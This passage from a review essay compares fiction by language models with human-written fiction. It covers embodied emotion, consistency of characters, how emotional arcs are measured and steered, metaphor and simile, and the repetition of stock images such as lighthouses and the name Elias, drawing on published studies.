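StoryScope, which compared published short stories with versions by five newer models, provides the clearest evidence of differences in how stories convey feelings. Russell and colleagues found that 81 percent of the model stories conveyed emotion through physical sensations and bodily metaphors, compared with 38 percent of the human ones. Only 8 percent of the model stories relied on explicit emotion words, compared with 29 percent of the human ones. These labels describe whole stories, so a story labeled as conveying emotion through physical sensations can still contain a word like "afraid".

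The models also used settings to reflect a character's state of mind more heavily than the human authors did. Smells appeared in 82 percent of the models' stories, compared with 57 percent of the human ones. Russell and colleagues give the example of fear, where a human author might write that a character "felt afraid", while a model describes a tightening chest, cold sweat and dimming lamplight.

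Suppose that Ruth's husband, Paul, died a week ago while his car was being repaired. A writer can name what she feels:

> The garage rang to say that Paul's car was ready, and Ruth was overcome with grief.

The writer can also put the feeling in her body:

> The garage rang to say that Paul's car was ready. Ruth's chest tightened. Her breath caught, and the cold of the kitchen tiles crept up through her feet.

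Or the writer can leave it to subtext, which means that the reader has to work it out from what the characters say and do:

> The garage rang to say that Paul's car was ready. Ruth asked if they had fixed the driver's window, the one that always stuck. They had. "He'll be pleased," she said.

When the writer names Ruth's emotion, readers only have to take the writer's word for it. Naming it is quick and can be exact. If Ruth felt relief as well as grief, the writer could say so in three more words.

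The version that describes the body is longer and less precise. A tight chest could mean grief, fear, anger or illness, and readers can tell which only because they know about Paul. They can do this fairly easily because they have seen the same symptoms in many other stories.

The subtext version is the hardest to follow because readers have to remember that Paul is dead, notice that Ruth is talking as if he were alive, and decide whether she has forgotten for a moment or can't bear to tell a stranger. Anyone who has missed the death will see only a conversation about a car window. A writer therefore can't use subtext for everything, and most novels mix all three methods.

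Writing teachers often tell students to "show, don't tell". Models follow this advice more strictly than published authors when they write about feelings, but they break it when they write about themes. A model might describe Ruth's tight chest on the first page, then end the story by explaining that grief is only love with nowhere to go. The plot comparison showed that model stories are more likely to have a narrator who explains the theme. Characters also do some of the explaining, and dialogue serves as philosophical debate in 59 percent of the model stories, compared with 34 percent of the human ones.

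Showing feelings through the body and explaining the theme both leave readers little to work out, although the two habits look contradictory. The purpose of showing a feeling is to let readers discover it for themselves, but a tight chest after bad news makes the feeling obvious. The models seem to have learned to describe the body and avoid the emotion word without learning the purpose of that advice. This is an interpretation, since StoryScope measured features of the stories and not why the models write them that way.

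The themes in the prompts may account for some of the explaining, but the plot summaries seem less likely to account for physical reactions such as sweating.

More than a third of the published stories relied on embodied emotion, and it isn't bad in itself, but it may become more of a problem in longer works. Readers will accept one tight chest in a short story, but a novel that shows every strong feeling through physical symptoms will soon have to repeat them.

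### Consistent characters and complex ones

A character who is kind in one chapter and cruel in the next may be complex, or the model may have failed to keep his personality consistent. Readers often can't tell which until later. Snape's behaviour seems inconsistent for much of the Harry Potter series and makes sense only when readers learn his history.

Safeguards against mistakes in some writing systems could therefore also make characters less complex. Magnet, for example, has a critic that sends back any action it flags as out of character. The critic would catch a gentle priest starting a fight for no reason, but it might also reject a single cruel act that makes him interesting.

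The models seem to write morally simpler characters. StoryScope found morally ambivalent protagonists in 38 percent of the model stories and 59 percent of the human ones. This doesn't show that consistency is the cause, because post-training may favour likeable heroes, or the short prompts may have left out what made the original characters ambivalent.

The best evidence against a conflict between coherence and complexity comes from the 100 stories that the students labelled for CASPER. They considered 97 percent of the protagonists coherent and 87 percent complex, so at least 84 percent were both. However, the standard for complexity can't have been very demanding if nearly nine in ten protagonists met it in a story of a few pages. It is also much easier to keep a character coherent for a few pages than for a whole novel.

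In the WSE-bench tests, using a separate model call for each character made stories richer but slightly less consistent. This is the closest thing to a trade-off in longer texts, but richness in these tests is a measure of events, and more events don't necessarily make characters more complex.

The usual method of counting contradictions does little to discourage complex characters. The character errors in ConStory-Bench concern memory, knowledge and skills, so a loyal friend turning traitor does not in itself count as an error.

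## Emotional arcs across a whole story

A story can convey each feeling well and still be monotonous if the feelings never build or change. Researchers study this movement as an emotional arc, which is how valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a passage feels) changes from beginning to end. The best-known study of arcs in fiction written by language models found in 2024 that GPT-4's plots were too cheerful and too calm. Researchers have since built several systems to steer the arc, and it is no longer clear that the newest models write cheerful plots by default.

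### How to measure an arc

The usual method is to cut a story into passages, score each one for valence, smooth the scores and plot them. Suppose that a story has eight passages, scored from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant). A single joke can lift the score of one passage in a sad chapter, so the smoothed score $s_i$ averages each passage's score $v_i$ with those of its two neighbours:

$$s_i = \frac{v_{i-1} + v_i + v_{i+1}}{3}$$

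| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Smoothed | – | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.27 | −0.37 | −0.17 | 0.20 | – |

The smoothed score of the second passage, for example, is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37. The first and last passages have only one neighbour each, so they get no smoothed score. The story starts well, gets worse and recovers, a shape known as "man in a hole". Smoothing makes the shape easier to see, but it makes the low point shallower and cuts off the happiest part of the ending. In a novel, where each average covers far more text, a brief shock can vanish.

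The scores can come from a list of words that people have rated, a trained classifier or a language model. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Emotional Dynamics for Art Therapy*, chose a word list for its stable, easily explained results, and they cite research in which language models did about equally well. Elkins, whose group has measured arcs in hundreds of novels, is more cautious about long texts. She cites work by her collaborator Jon Chun in which models with reported accuracies above 97 percent on short texts were much less stable when recovering the arc of a long narrative.

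The phone call about Paul's car shows some of the method's limits. When Ruth says of her dead husband, "He'll be pleased," a word list counts "pleased" as a happy word. It miscounts ironic remarks in the same way. If Ruth felt relief as well as grief, the two might cancel out and leave a score near zero, like that of a neutral passage. Valence also can't distinguish terror from boredom, since both are unpleasant. Separating them requires a second curve for arousal, which is how calm or intense a passage feels.

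An arc may also track the wrong person's feelings. If a character happily accepts a drink that readers know is poisoned, a curve based on the character's feelings would rise just as readers become alarmed.

### GPT-4's film plots

In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared film synopses written by humans and by a model. They collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent, lesser-known films and had GPT-4 write a new one for each from a reworded title, the genre and the opening situation. The synopses they studied averaged about 700 words. Sixteen people who had studied English or had experience in story analysis labelled 440 of the synopses, with three people per synopsis. They chose one of seven shapes to describe how the protagonist's fortunes changed and marked where five turning points occurred.

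"Man in a hole" was the most common shape in the human plots, and GPT-4 used it in more than half of its plots. Steady falls made up 14.6 percent of the human plots but only 1.3 percent of GPT-4's. Plots that fall, rise and fall again made up 9.3 percent of the human plots and 1.7 percent of GPT-4's. Steady rises were more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0 percent compared with 4.4 percent of the human plots.

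GPT-4 placed the early turning points, up to the protagonist's point of no return, about where the human writers did. But its major setback and climax came too soon. Tian and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often introduced these crises briefly and resolved them quickly. One reader complained that everything went according to the characters' plans, or that they settled conflicts by "talking it out".

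To measure valence and arousal, the team had GPT-4 identify the main character and give three adjectives for that character's feelings in every sentence, then looked up the adjectives in a rated word list. GPT-4's plots were more pleasant and less intense than the human ones, and both gaps widened in the second half of the stories. The team called the model's stories "homogeneously positive". GPT-4 was interpreting its own characters, which could have biased the scores, but the people who labelled the shapes found the same preference for happy outcomes.

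The team also tested whether planning would help. GPT-4 wrote stories from three outlines: an ordinary one, one in which it had marked the point of no return, setback and climax, and one that used a human writer's setback and climax. Readers ranked the three versions without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each came first.

| Outline | Suspense | Emotional effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
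| Ordinary | 7.9% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| With GPT-4's turning points | 48.3% | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| With human turning points | 46.1% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

The study's abstract reports an improvement of "over 40%". For suspense, this means that the share of first places rose from 7.9 to 48.3 percent, not that the stories became 40 percent more suspenseful. The gain is still large, and GPT-4 achieved it with its own turning points, so at least part of the flatness was a default that better instructions could change. Human turning points were more moving but sometimes didn't fit the rest of the plot.

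GPT-4 was less reliable when asked for a particular shape. It succeeded 54 percent of the time on average. Its success rate was 71 percent for "man in a hole" (a fall followed by a rise), and 33 percent each for a steady fall and for a rise, a fall and a second rise. A tendency to avoid unhappy endings can't fully explain the failures, because GPT-4 produced a rise followed by a fall 67 percent of the time.

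These results are out of date, since the model is from June 2023. They are also based on synopses, which contain the events of a story but little of the prose that would make readers feel anything about them.

### Attempts to steer the arc

Later systems plan the arc first, then have the model follow it as it writes. *All Stories Are One Story* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a role-playing game, using GPT-4o mini. A player supplies a short premise, and the system labels each scene "rise" or "fall". In a second pass, the model rewrites the rising scenes in a hopeful tone and the falling ones in a more sombre one.

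Wen and colleagues generated ten seven-scene stories for each of six emotional arcs and scored the scenes with an emotion classifier. Arcs that changed direction mostly came out in the intended shape. Steady rises and steady falls stayed roughly flat or wavered, and most scenes of every type scored above zero. The flatness probably comes from the instructions. In a steady fall, every scene has the same label and the same instruction to be sombre, but nothing tells the model to make each scene darker than the last. That doesn't explain the mostly positive scores, which the researchers say could be due to either the stories or the classifier.

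Thirteen of sixteen players correctly identified the version with an arc, and they rated it more enjoyable, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.3. But the version without an arc was also generated without the rewriting pass. Some players described the arc version as better written or more detailed, so the extra revision may account for part of its appeal.

*SENSE* (Xia, Carrasco Velo and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and a longer form, the visual novel (an illustrated story with choices for the player). Its system also labels each part of the story as a rise or a fall. A separate model then scored every sentence from 0 to 1 for valence and arousal, and the team counted the sentences that fell clearly outside the neutral middle.

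| System | Valence outside the neutral range | Arousal outside the neutral range |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier visual-novel generator | 15.3% | 86.9% |
| SENSE without its story planner | 21.0% | 84.6% |
| Full SENSE | 23.6% | 85.0% |

SENSE made valence more pronounced and left arousal close to the model's default. Xia and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat "rise" and "fall" as instructions about valence. If so, the result shows that arousal doesn't automatically change with valence, but a model might still be able to vary arousal on request.

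The measure is also a poor test of an emotional arc because it counts distance from neutral in either direction. A very calm sentence counts the same as a very intense one, and a story with its happy and sad scenes in the wrong order would not score lower. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of system. When the team repeated the test with Qwen 3.6, the earlier generator scored 34.2 percent for valence, well above full SENSE on GPT-5 mini.

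Eighteen people played one SENSE story and one from the earlier generator. Twelve thought the SENSE story had the clearer emotional arc, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. They split nine to nine on which story they enjoyed more.

The most elaborate of these systems is EC-Script, which Wang and colleagues designed to write scripts for art therapy. It works from the whole story down to the single scene:

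1. The model divides the chosen arc into stages and gives the protagonist an emotion for each. A program checks these emotions against a word list and asks for changes if they don't follow the arc.
2. The model creates the characters and plans the scenes around them.
3. It sets numerical targets for each scene and character, covering valence, arousal and how much in control the character feels. A target can change during a scene.
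4. It writes the script one scene at a time.

The team tested EC-Script on 48 premises with GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a word list to extract each script's arc, smoothed it, and measured its distance from the target with a method that lets one curve stretch in time to match another. EC-Script came closest to the target with all three models. With Claude, its average distance was 49.4, compared with 64.2 to 75.7 for three other systems. Its scripts were also longer, which could make the word scores less noisy. Length can't be the main reason for the closer match, though, because Dramatron, an older script-writing system, had the worst match with Claude even though its scripts were nearly as long.

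This test can't detect a positive skew, because the team rescaled every arc so that its lowest point was −1 and its highest was 1. A story that only moved between mildly pleasant and pleasant could therefore match a tragedy perfectly. Stretching the curves in time also partly hides a climax that comes too early, which was one of GPT-4's main faults in 2024. EC-Script sets targets for arousal too, but the extracted arcs measure only valence, so they don't show whether the intensity followed the plan.

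Most of the benefit seems to come from the broader planning. An LLM judge scored how well GPT-4.1's scripts followed the requested arc, and the average rose from 80.3 with only the first stage to 89.1 with character and scene planning. Adding numerical targets raised it by two more points and made the scores more consistent. Agents' Room, a system that combines several model calls, still scored higher than EC-Script on coherence with every model. Wang and colleagues have not yet tried the scripts in therapy.

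### Who sets the mood in co-writing

The steering systems fix the arc in advance, but many people write with a model by taking turns. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) examines 87 stories in which a person and a model took ten turns each, writing 25 to 30 words at a time. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Fundal and Bizzoni used a language model's numerical representation of each turn to place it on a scale from negative to positive.

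The models followed shifts in emotional tone more often than people did. When a person's turn became more positive or negative, the model's reply shifted the same way 59 percent of the time, while people shifted with the model 49 percent of the time. A more detailed analysis found some adaptation in both directions. Even the models followed only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.23 between a person's turn and the reply.

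The person also wrote first in every story, which gave people an advantage in setting the initial mood. A follow-up, *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026), added 36 stories by pairs of people and 80 by pairs of models. Partners differed most in average valence when a person wrote with a model. The models again adapted more than the people did, but this isn't independent confirmation because the follow-up reused the earlier study's human–model data. The gap in adaptation between partners was not reliably larger in mixed pairs than in the others, so some of the imbalance may be normal when any two authors take turns.

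Models readily build on ideas from both people and other models. Fundal and colleagues measured how much each turn helped to predict the next one. A person's turn reduced the unpredictability of a model's reply by 30 percent, and another model's turn reduced it by 38 percent. People's replies were much harder to predict from the previous turn, which reduced their unpredictability by 12 percent when it came from a model and 17 percent when it came from a person. People may therefore set the direction mainly because models follow whatever comes before.

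The stories were about 500 words long, so neither study can show whether small shifts in one direction would add up over a novel or the person would keep correcting them.

### Whether newer models are still too positive

The strongest evidence for a positive skew comes from older or smaller models. It includes GPT-4's film plots, GPT-4o mini's game stories, and a 2025 study by Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers, cited by Elkins, of 11,800 stories that GPT-4o mini wrote from a single prompt. In most of those 11,800 stories, someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. The mostly friendly character networks in stories by models from 2024 are also consistent with a positive skew.

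The co-writing results are more mixed. The models' turns were more positive than the people's on average (0.004 against −0.089), but the average hides large differences:

| Writer | Average valence |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.015 |
| All people | −0.089 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.219 |

Claude wrote more negatively than the average person. Its replies were still more negative when Fundal and Bizzoni accounted for the mood of the preceding turn, so gloomier partners don't fully explain the difference. With only 18 to 26 stories per model, the exact order of the models is uncertain, but they clearly don't all have a positive baseline.

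StoryScope tagged 88 percent of the settings written by Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, as bleak and oppressive. These were the bleakest settings of the five models in the study, so Gemini has no general difficulty with dark material. But Gemini also assigned the tags, and it may apply "bleak" more readily than a human reader would. Sedaghat Payam notes more broadly that a label like this is only an indicator of the literary concept behind it. The premises may also have contributed to the bleakness, because they came from published stories, including some by horror writers.

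A happy story can also have a bleak setting, which gives a steady rise to good fortune its low starting point and makes a reconciliation in the last scene more touching. Gemini combined the bleakest settings with the tidiest endings. Across all five models, endings favoured inner understanding or acceptance more than human-written endings did. Acceptance needn't be happy, since a character can accept a death, but it does make an ending calmer. GPT-5.4 was a partial exception because it tended to leave reconciliations ambiguous.

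The claim that models write only cheerful stories is therefore out of date. It is still plausible that they let things go wrong in a story but tend to resolve the distress by the end. StoryScope's features support this only indirectly, because they don't trace emotional valence through a story. The obvious next step is to repeat the 2024 comparison with full-length stories by current models, without rescaling the arcs, and look closely at the last fifth of each story.

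### Feeling at every scale

Even a story with the right arc may fail to move readers. Elkins argues that moving fiction has a "multi-scale emotional architecture", in which word choice, sentence rhythm, the build-up within scenes and the arc of the whole book work together. Writers need to prepare for a climax in the prose long before it happens.

In the piano tuner's story, for instance, the flood in the fourth chapter could come at the right point and produce a suitable dip in the emotional curve. A novelist might also prepare for the flood by using colder words in the quarrel over the fence, shortening the sentences as the river rises, and ending each scene with Ines a little less sure of herself. A model that describes the flood in the same even tone as the piano lesson leaves out this preparation.

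Elkins considers this kind of structure more basic than plot. Her group found strong emotional arcs even in novels where little happens, such as Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*. The high and low points in that novel belong to different characters. She thinks models struggle with such arcs because they would have to look far ahead and make each sentence fit both the sentences around it and the whole book.

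Her evidence is suggestive but indirect. She quotes a reviewer of *Death of an Author*, an AI-assisted novella from 2023, who complained of an "eerie placidity" even during alarming events. She also relies on the GPT-4 film plots, which had flat arousal but were too short to show how feeling builds over a book. Neither source measures coordination between the levels. She presents her explanation as a suspicion and acknowledges that better planning removed part of the problem in 2024.

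Any text has an arc once a program averages its words, so measuring more arcs won't show whether coordination matters as much as Elkins believes. A direct test would keep the arc fixed and change the coordination. An editor could take a story that readers find moving, alter its sentence rhythms and move the emotional words around within each scene, while keeping the events and the smoothed curve the same. A second version would need equally heavy edits that leave the emotional pattern alone, since any clumsy rewriting might weaken the story. If readers were just as moved by both versions, coordination would matter less than Elkins believes.

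That would test only her claim about fiction. To test her claim about models, researchers could have the same model write stories to the same arc, some in one pass and others with several rounds of revision. If revision improved the coordination and readers found the revised stories more moving, the main obstacle would be how people use the models. If revision made no difference even with the strongest models of late 2026, her case for a deeper limit would be much stronger.

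## Metaphor, simile and other literary devices

Metaphors are among the easiest parts of fiction to test because each one fits on a single line. In tests of that length, models do about as well as ordinary people, and sometimes better. But when researchers compare many of the models' metaphors or stories, they find the same few images repeated. These short tests can't show whether a model can sustain a pattern of images through a whole book.

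### How a metaphor works

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, as if it were another, the source, and carries some features of the source over to the target. A simile does the same but marks the comparison with a word such as "like" or "as". *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) distinguishes the mental association, called a conceptual mapping, from the words that express it. One mapping can produce many metaphors. For example, people who think of time as money can talk about spending, saving or wasting it.

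The flood in the piano tuner's story could have a stock metaphor:

> The river was a hungry beast.

The target is the river and the source is a predator. Readers carry over the danger and the swallowing, and leave behind the fur. The comparison fits, but readers have met so many hungry rivers and fires that they hardly picture the animal. A fresher metaphor might be:

> The river was a bailiff, working its way up the lane and trying every door.

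A slow flood can be aptly compared to a bailiff, though readers need a moment to see why. A bailiff seizes goods from people who haven't paid their debts. He goes from house to house without hurrying, and pleading doesn't stop him.

A metaphor has to be apt as well as new. "The river was a stapler" is newer than either version, but the comparison doesn't help describe the river. On scales from 0 to 100, the beast might score 10 for novelty and 90 for aptness, and the stapler 90 for novelty and 10 for aptness. Both average 50, although one is a cliché and the other is nonsense, so researchers need to score the two qualities separately.

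### Students against models

Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 24 students and 20 language models. They tested four of the models again with temperature and nucleus settings at the maximum, which made 24 sets of answers for each group. Four of the eight tasks involved inventing words, and the other four involved figurative language, such as finding a new name for "angry small dogs". Each group gave 1,152 answers of up to five words.

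An automatic scorer that draws on GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48, and the gap was clearest in originality. The models led on six tasks and tied on one. The students did slightly better at finding harsher and milder terms for the same thing, scoring 0.33 to the models' 0.29. The best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.64, and the best student scored 0.56.

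The students were all non-native speakers of English, so native speakers or professional writers might have done better. A scorer built on a language model may also give higher scores to the kind of answer that language models give. It rates the originality of each answer separately, so resembling everyone else's answers doesn't lower the score. The student whose answers were least like the others', who invented "LLMoron" for a person who relies completely on chatbots, ranked only in the middle of the students.

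When Dinu and colleagues read the answers themselves, they noticed a difference that the scores did not show. The models produced a great variety of words, such as "pawtato" and "oinkectomy", but mostly followed the normal rules for forming them. The students more often bent the rules, for example by adding "-ish" to a verb to make "scrollish". For the angry small dogs, models offered "pocket-size volcanoes" and "tiny temper tantrum terrors", and many of their answers reused words such as "tiny", "fury" and "tornado". Students offered "electrocuted hotdogs" and "backing vocals from the back yard".

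The volcano comparison fits, but eruptions are a stock metaphor for anger. The hotdog comparison is stranger and captures the dog's shape and shaking as well as its mood. But this was a brief, informal reading, and the most striking examples may not be typical.

### Good metaphors that resemble each other

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested whether help from a model makes people's metaphors more alike. In March 2026, 644 people, about half native speakers of English, wrote metaphors for four bad experiences, such as their most boring class and the messiest room they had lived in. For each experience, they completed the phrase "It feels like" and added a short explanation.

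One group wrote without AI. A second group received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o and could use, change or ignore them. A third group thought of their own metaphors and then received five suggested explanations.

To measure variety, a program converted each metaphor into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Dong and Yakura compared each vector $e_i$ with the average of the other $n-1$ vectors for the same topic and group:

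$$s_i = \cos\left(e_i,\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j\right)$$

A higher value means that the metaphor is more like the rest. The table gives the averages.

| Writers | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When GPT-4o supplied ideas, the native speakers' similarity score rose by 0.036, about one and a half times the gap between native and non-native speakers who wrote without AI. When GPT-4o only suggested explanations, the metaphors stayed nearly as varied as without it, but the explanations became more similar in style.

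Another 351 people rated the answers from 0 to 100 without knowing how they were written. Dong and Yakura combined the ratings for novelty and surprise into a novelty score, and those for aptness and quality of explanation into an aptness score. GPT-4o's ideas helped the weakest metaphors most. They raised the aptness score by 3.1 points for native speakers and 3.7 for non-native speakers. They also raised the novelty score by 4.8 points for native speakers but made no reliable difference to it for non-native speakers.

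The native speakers' metaphors could be rated more novel while becoming more alike because each rater saw only six metaphors per topic, from all three groups. A comparison can surprise a reader who sees it once, even if dozens of other writers have used it.

Dong and Yakura also replaced the participants with GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B, which answered as simulated people with the same ages, education, first languages and other details. Each model's metaphors were even less varied than the metaphors people wrote with GPT-4o's ideas. Claude's were the most varied, with about three quarters of the variety of the metaphors people wrote without AI. Writing in the simulated person's first language and then translating increased the variety, but it stayed below that of people's metaphors. At a temperature of 2.0, GPT-4o mini's variety rose further, but one word in seven was gibberish.

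Because the simulated people answered separately, the experiment doesn't show how varied the metaphors would be if one model wrote them all in a single list and could avoid repeating itself. Writing a single list would be closer to writing a novel.

### Similes in every sentence

A text can also contain many literary devices without being original. Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, had six models each write 100 literary sentences in Persian about love, longing, friendship, hope and despair. Two people identified the similes, metaphors, hyperbole (deliberate exaggeration) and antithesis (a pairing of opposites), because the language models the team tried for this task kept confusing similes with metaphors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the sentences for creativity.

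GPT-4.1 used the most devices, with a simile in every one of its 100 sentences, but scored fairly low for originality. Qwen2.5-VL-32B used devices more selectively and scored higher for originality, at 3.63 out of 5, but had the lowest score for fluency. One of the three questions behind the originality score is whether the sentence contains such a device. GPT-4.1 should have done very well on that question, so it probably lost points on the other two, which concern clichés and resemblance to famous lines.

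DeepSeek-R1 also used many similes and metaphors, yet it had the highest creativity score overall, at 4.44. The comparison suggests that using more devices doesn't guarantee more creativity, but it covered only six models and included no statistical test, so it can't show which mixture works best.

The models also repeated the same images. In sentences about hope, GPT-4.1 used "night" 15 times and "heart" 11 times, and Gemma 3 used "dark" and "light" 17 times each. In the human sentences, which came from websites and blogs, no word except "hope" appeared more than five times. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the same sentence three times, calling love "the silent song of two hearts". Tourajmehr and colleagues replaced the duplicates, so DeepSeek-R1's high score doesn't reflect this repetition.

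### Understanding metaphors and using the senses

A model could produce good metaphors without understanding them well. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested understanding by giving seven open models pairs of sentences and asking whether the second follows from the first. To infer that a woman whose mind is "a steel trap" remembers everything, for example, a model has to know what the trap stands for. The researchers also had another model rewrite the metaphors in plain language. This should have made the task easier, but Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest models tested, did worse on all five collections of sentences. On one collection, its accuracy fell from 95.0 to 87.6 percent.

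The study concludes that the models relied on surface clues. In many of the original pairs, the two sentences differ by only a word or two, and the rewriting removes this overlap. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why the score was higher on the collection with the least overlap and the longest sentences (90.5 percent) than on another with more overlap and shorter sentences (85.2 percent). Some of the rewriting also changed the meaning of the sentences, as when "muse" became "model". The study is a good reason to distrust high scores on such tests, but it doesn't show that the models understood nothing.

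Metaphors that depend on the senses seem to be harder for models. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, asked three GPT models how familiar various metaphors were and compared their ratings with people's. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was 0.77 for metaphors about mental qualities, such as "Parents are shields", and 0.60 for physical ones, such as "Some singers are nightingales". It was also lower for metaphors about sounds than for those about motion (0.56 against 0.71), and slightly lower for the body than for objects. Each group contained only 32 to 62 metaphors, so the smaller differences could easily be chance, and rating metaphors is a different skill from writing them.

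Language models use sensory description heavily. In the StoryScope comparison by Russell and colleagues, smells were much more common in the model stories than in the human ones. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) found that four models, writing in English and German, wrote more than human authors about places as characters perceive them and less about places as settings for action. The difference in how much they wrote about perceived places was largest for GPT-4.1.

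A model can refer to the senses often and still understand them poorly. It can learn from its training text that vivid scenes mention smells without learning which smell would reveal something about a particular kitchen. None of these counts measures whether the details were well chosen.

### References to other works and to the reader

An allusion is a reference to another work, and it can be vague or specific. A character might remember "some old poem about a raven", or might keep a paperback of Poe in the glove box. Readers also learn something about the character from the paperback. Russell and colleagues found that 72 percent of the model stories relied on vague allusions, compared with 50 percent of the human ones. Only 24 percent of the model stories named a specific text or author, compared with 47 percent of the human ones. The short prompts may explain some of this gap, since they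 would often leave out details such as which books a character owns.

They also report that human authors address the reader directly more often than models do ("28% vs 7%"). These look like shares of stories, but the paper's full feature list gives the same numbers as averages on a scale of never, occasional asides and frequent address. If the scale runs from 0 to 2, an average of 0.28 could mean that 28 percent of the human stories contain occasional asides, that 14 percent address the reader frequently, or a mix of the two. The human average is still four times the models'.

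Most stories work well without a narrator who addresses the reader. But such a narrator needs opinions and a manner of speaking, so the gap may be a sign that the models choose less distinctive narrators, though the figures don't measure this.

### Irony, symbolism and subtext

Irony, symbolism and subtext are harder to count than similes because they depend on what the text leaves out. When Ruth says that her dead husband will be pleased about the car window, no word marks the line as figurative. Readers of an ironic remark similarly have to notice that the speaker means something other than what they say. A symbol is an object that takes on a wider meaning, as the locked room might if Ines kept finding reasons not to open it.

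Mirowski and colleagues cite 2024 research in which writers complained that model prose lacked symbolism and subtext. These complaints are useful evidence about older models, but they don't show how often the problem occurs or whether newer models have it.

The evidence on irony concerns how models interpret it. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had people and four models rate 240 sentences of dialogue for six qualities, including sarcasm and idiom. People and models gave similar ratings but differed in which sentences they treated as alike, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. In a separate comparison of three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, size made little difference. Recognizing a sarcastic line is easier than writing a scene in which readers notice the sarcasm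 without being told.

Indirect evidence on symbolism runs against the writers' complaint. Russell and colleagues report that model stories averaged 4.07, and human stories 3.58, on a five-point scale for how far the setting mirrors a character's state of mind. CASPER also labelled more model-written protagonists as symbolic than human-written ones, although it was not very accurate on that question. Model stories may therefore contain plenty of symbols that are too obvious to impress a writer, such as a storm during a quarrel. Readers have even less to discover when the narrator also explains the theme.

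This explanation needs a controlled test, because neither the complaints nor the feature counts measure what readers infer. Researchers could give models and human writers the same scene and forbid them to state one fact, such as the husband's death. Readers would say what they thought had happened and how they knew. The subtext would be too faint if hardly anyone worked it out, and too plain if everyone did but found the scene heavy-handed.

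### Stock images and phrases

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found the same images repeated across 20,000 stories. They collected the stories in about April 2026 from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using five variations on the prompt "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories and the word "keeper" in 48.1 percent. The name Elias appeared in 26.5 percent and was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels. At least one of 11 words, all names, jobs or places, appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

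A lighthouse is a convenient symbol because it already suggests light, danger and solitude. Using it doesn't make a single story worse, and someone who reads only that story can't tell that there are ten thousand others about lighthouse keepers. The prompts also contained so little that the models had to supply everything else themselves. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but their figures come only from the simple ones.

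Names are the easiest of these habits to measure. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of named characters and $c_i$ is how many have the $i$-th name. If three of ten characters are called Elara and the other seven all have different names, the chance is (3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 6.7 percent. With ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3 percent.

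When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the usual names, the models repeatedly used other names instead. The models also invented more names, so the share that appear in official records fell by more than half. Models could replace phrases in the same way, so a model that stops using one cliché hasn't necessarily become more original.

How researchers count stock phrases affects whether they would notice such a change. *Antislop* (2025) makes a separate list for each model of the words and short phrases that the model uses far more often than people do. The Slop-Score from the benchmark EQ-Bench instead uses a fixed list, according to *Output-Space Search* (2026). Overused words make up 60 percent of the score, "not X, but Y" constructions 25 percent and three-word phrases 15 percent. A newer model could improve its score by replacing the listed phrases with unlisted ones.

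Some well-known markers of model-written text seem to have become less common. *SlopBench* (2026) counts 16 classes of stock expression in several kinds of writing. Six of them, including three of the best known, were no more common in the median model's text than in human text. The em dash had the largest remaining gap, although the age of the human texts may account for part of it. The benchmark compares different models, so it doesn't show whether any one developer's models lost a habit between versions. The drop in em dashes in GPT-5.4 is one such change, but punctuation is easier to alter than a preference for particular images, such as lighthouses. A proper test would give the same prompts to successive versions and build a new list of overused images for each.

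### Images sustained over a book

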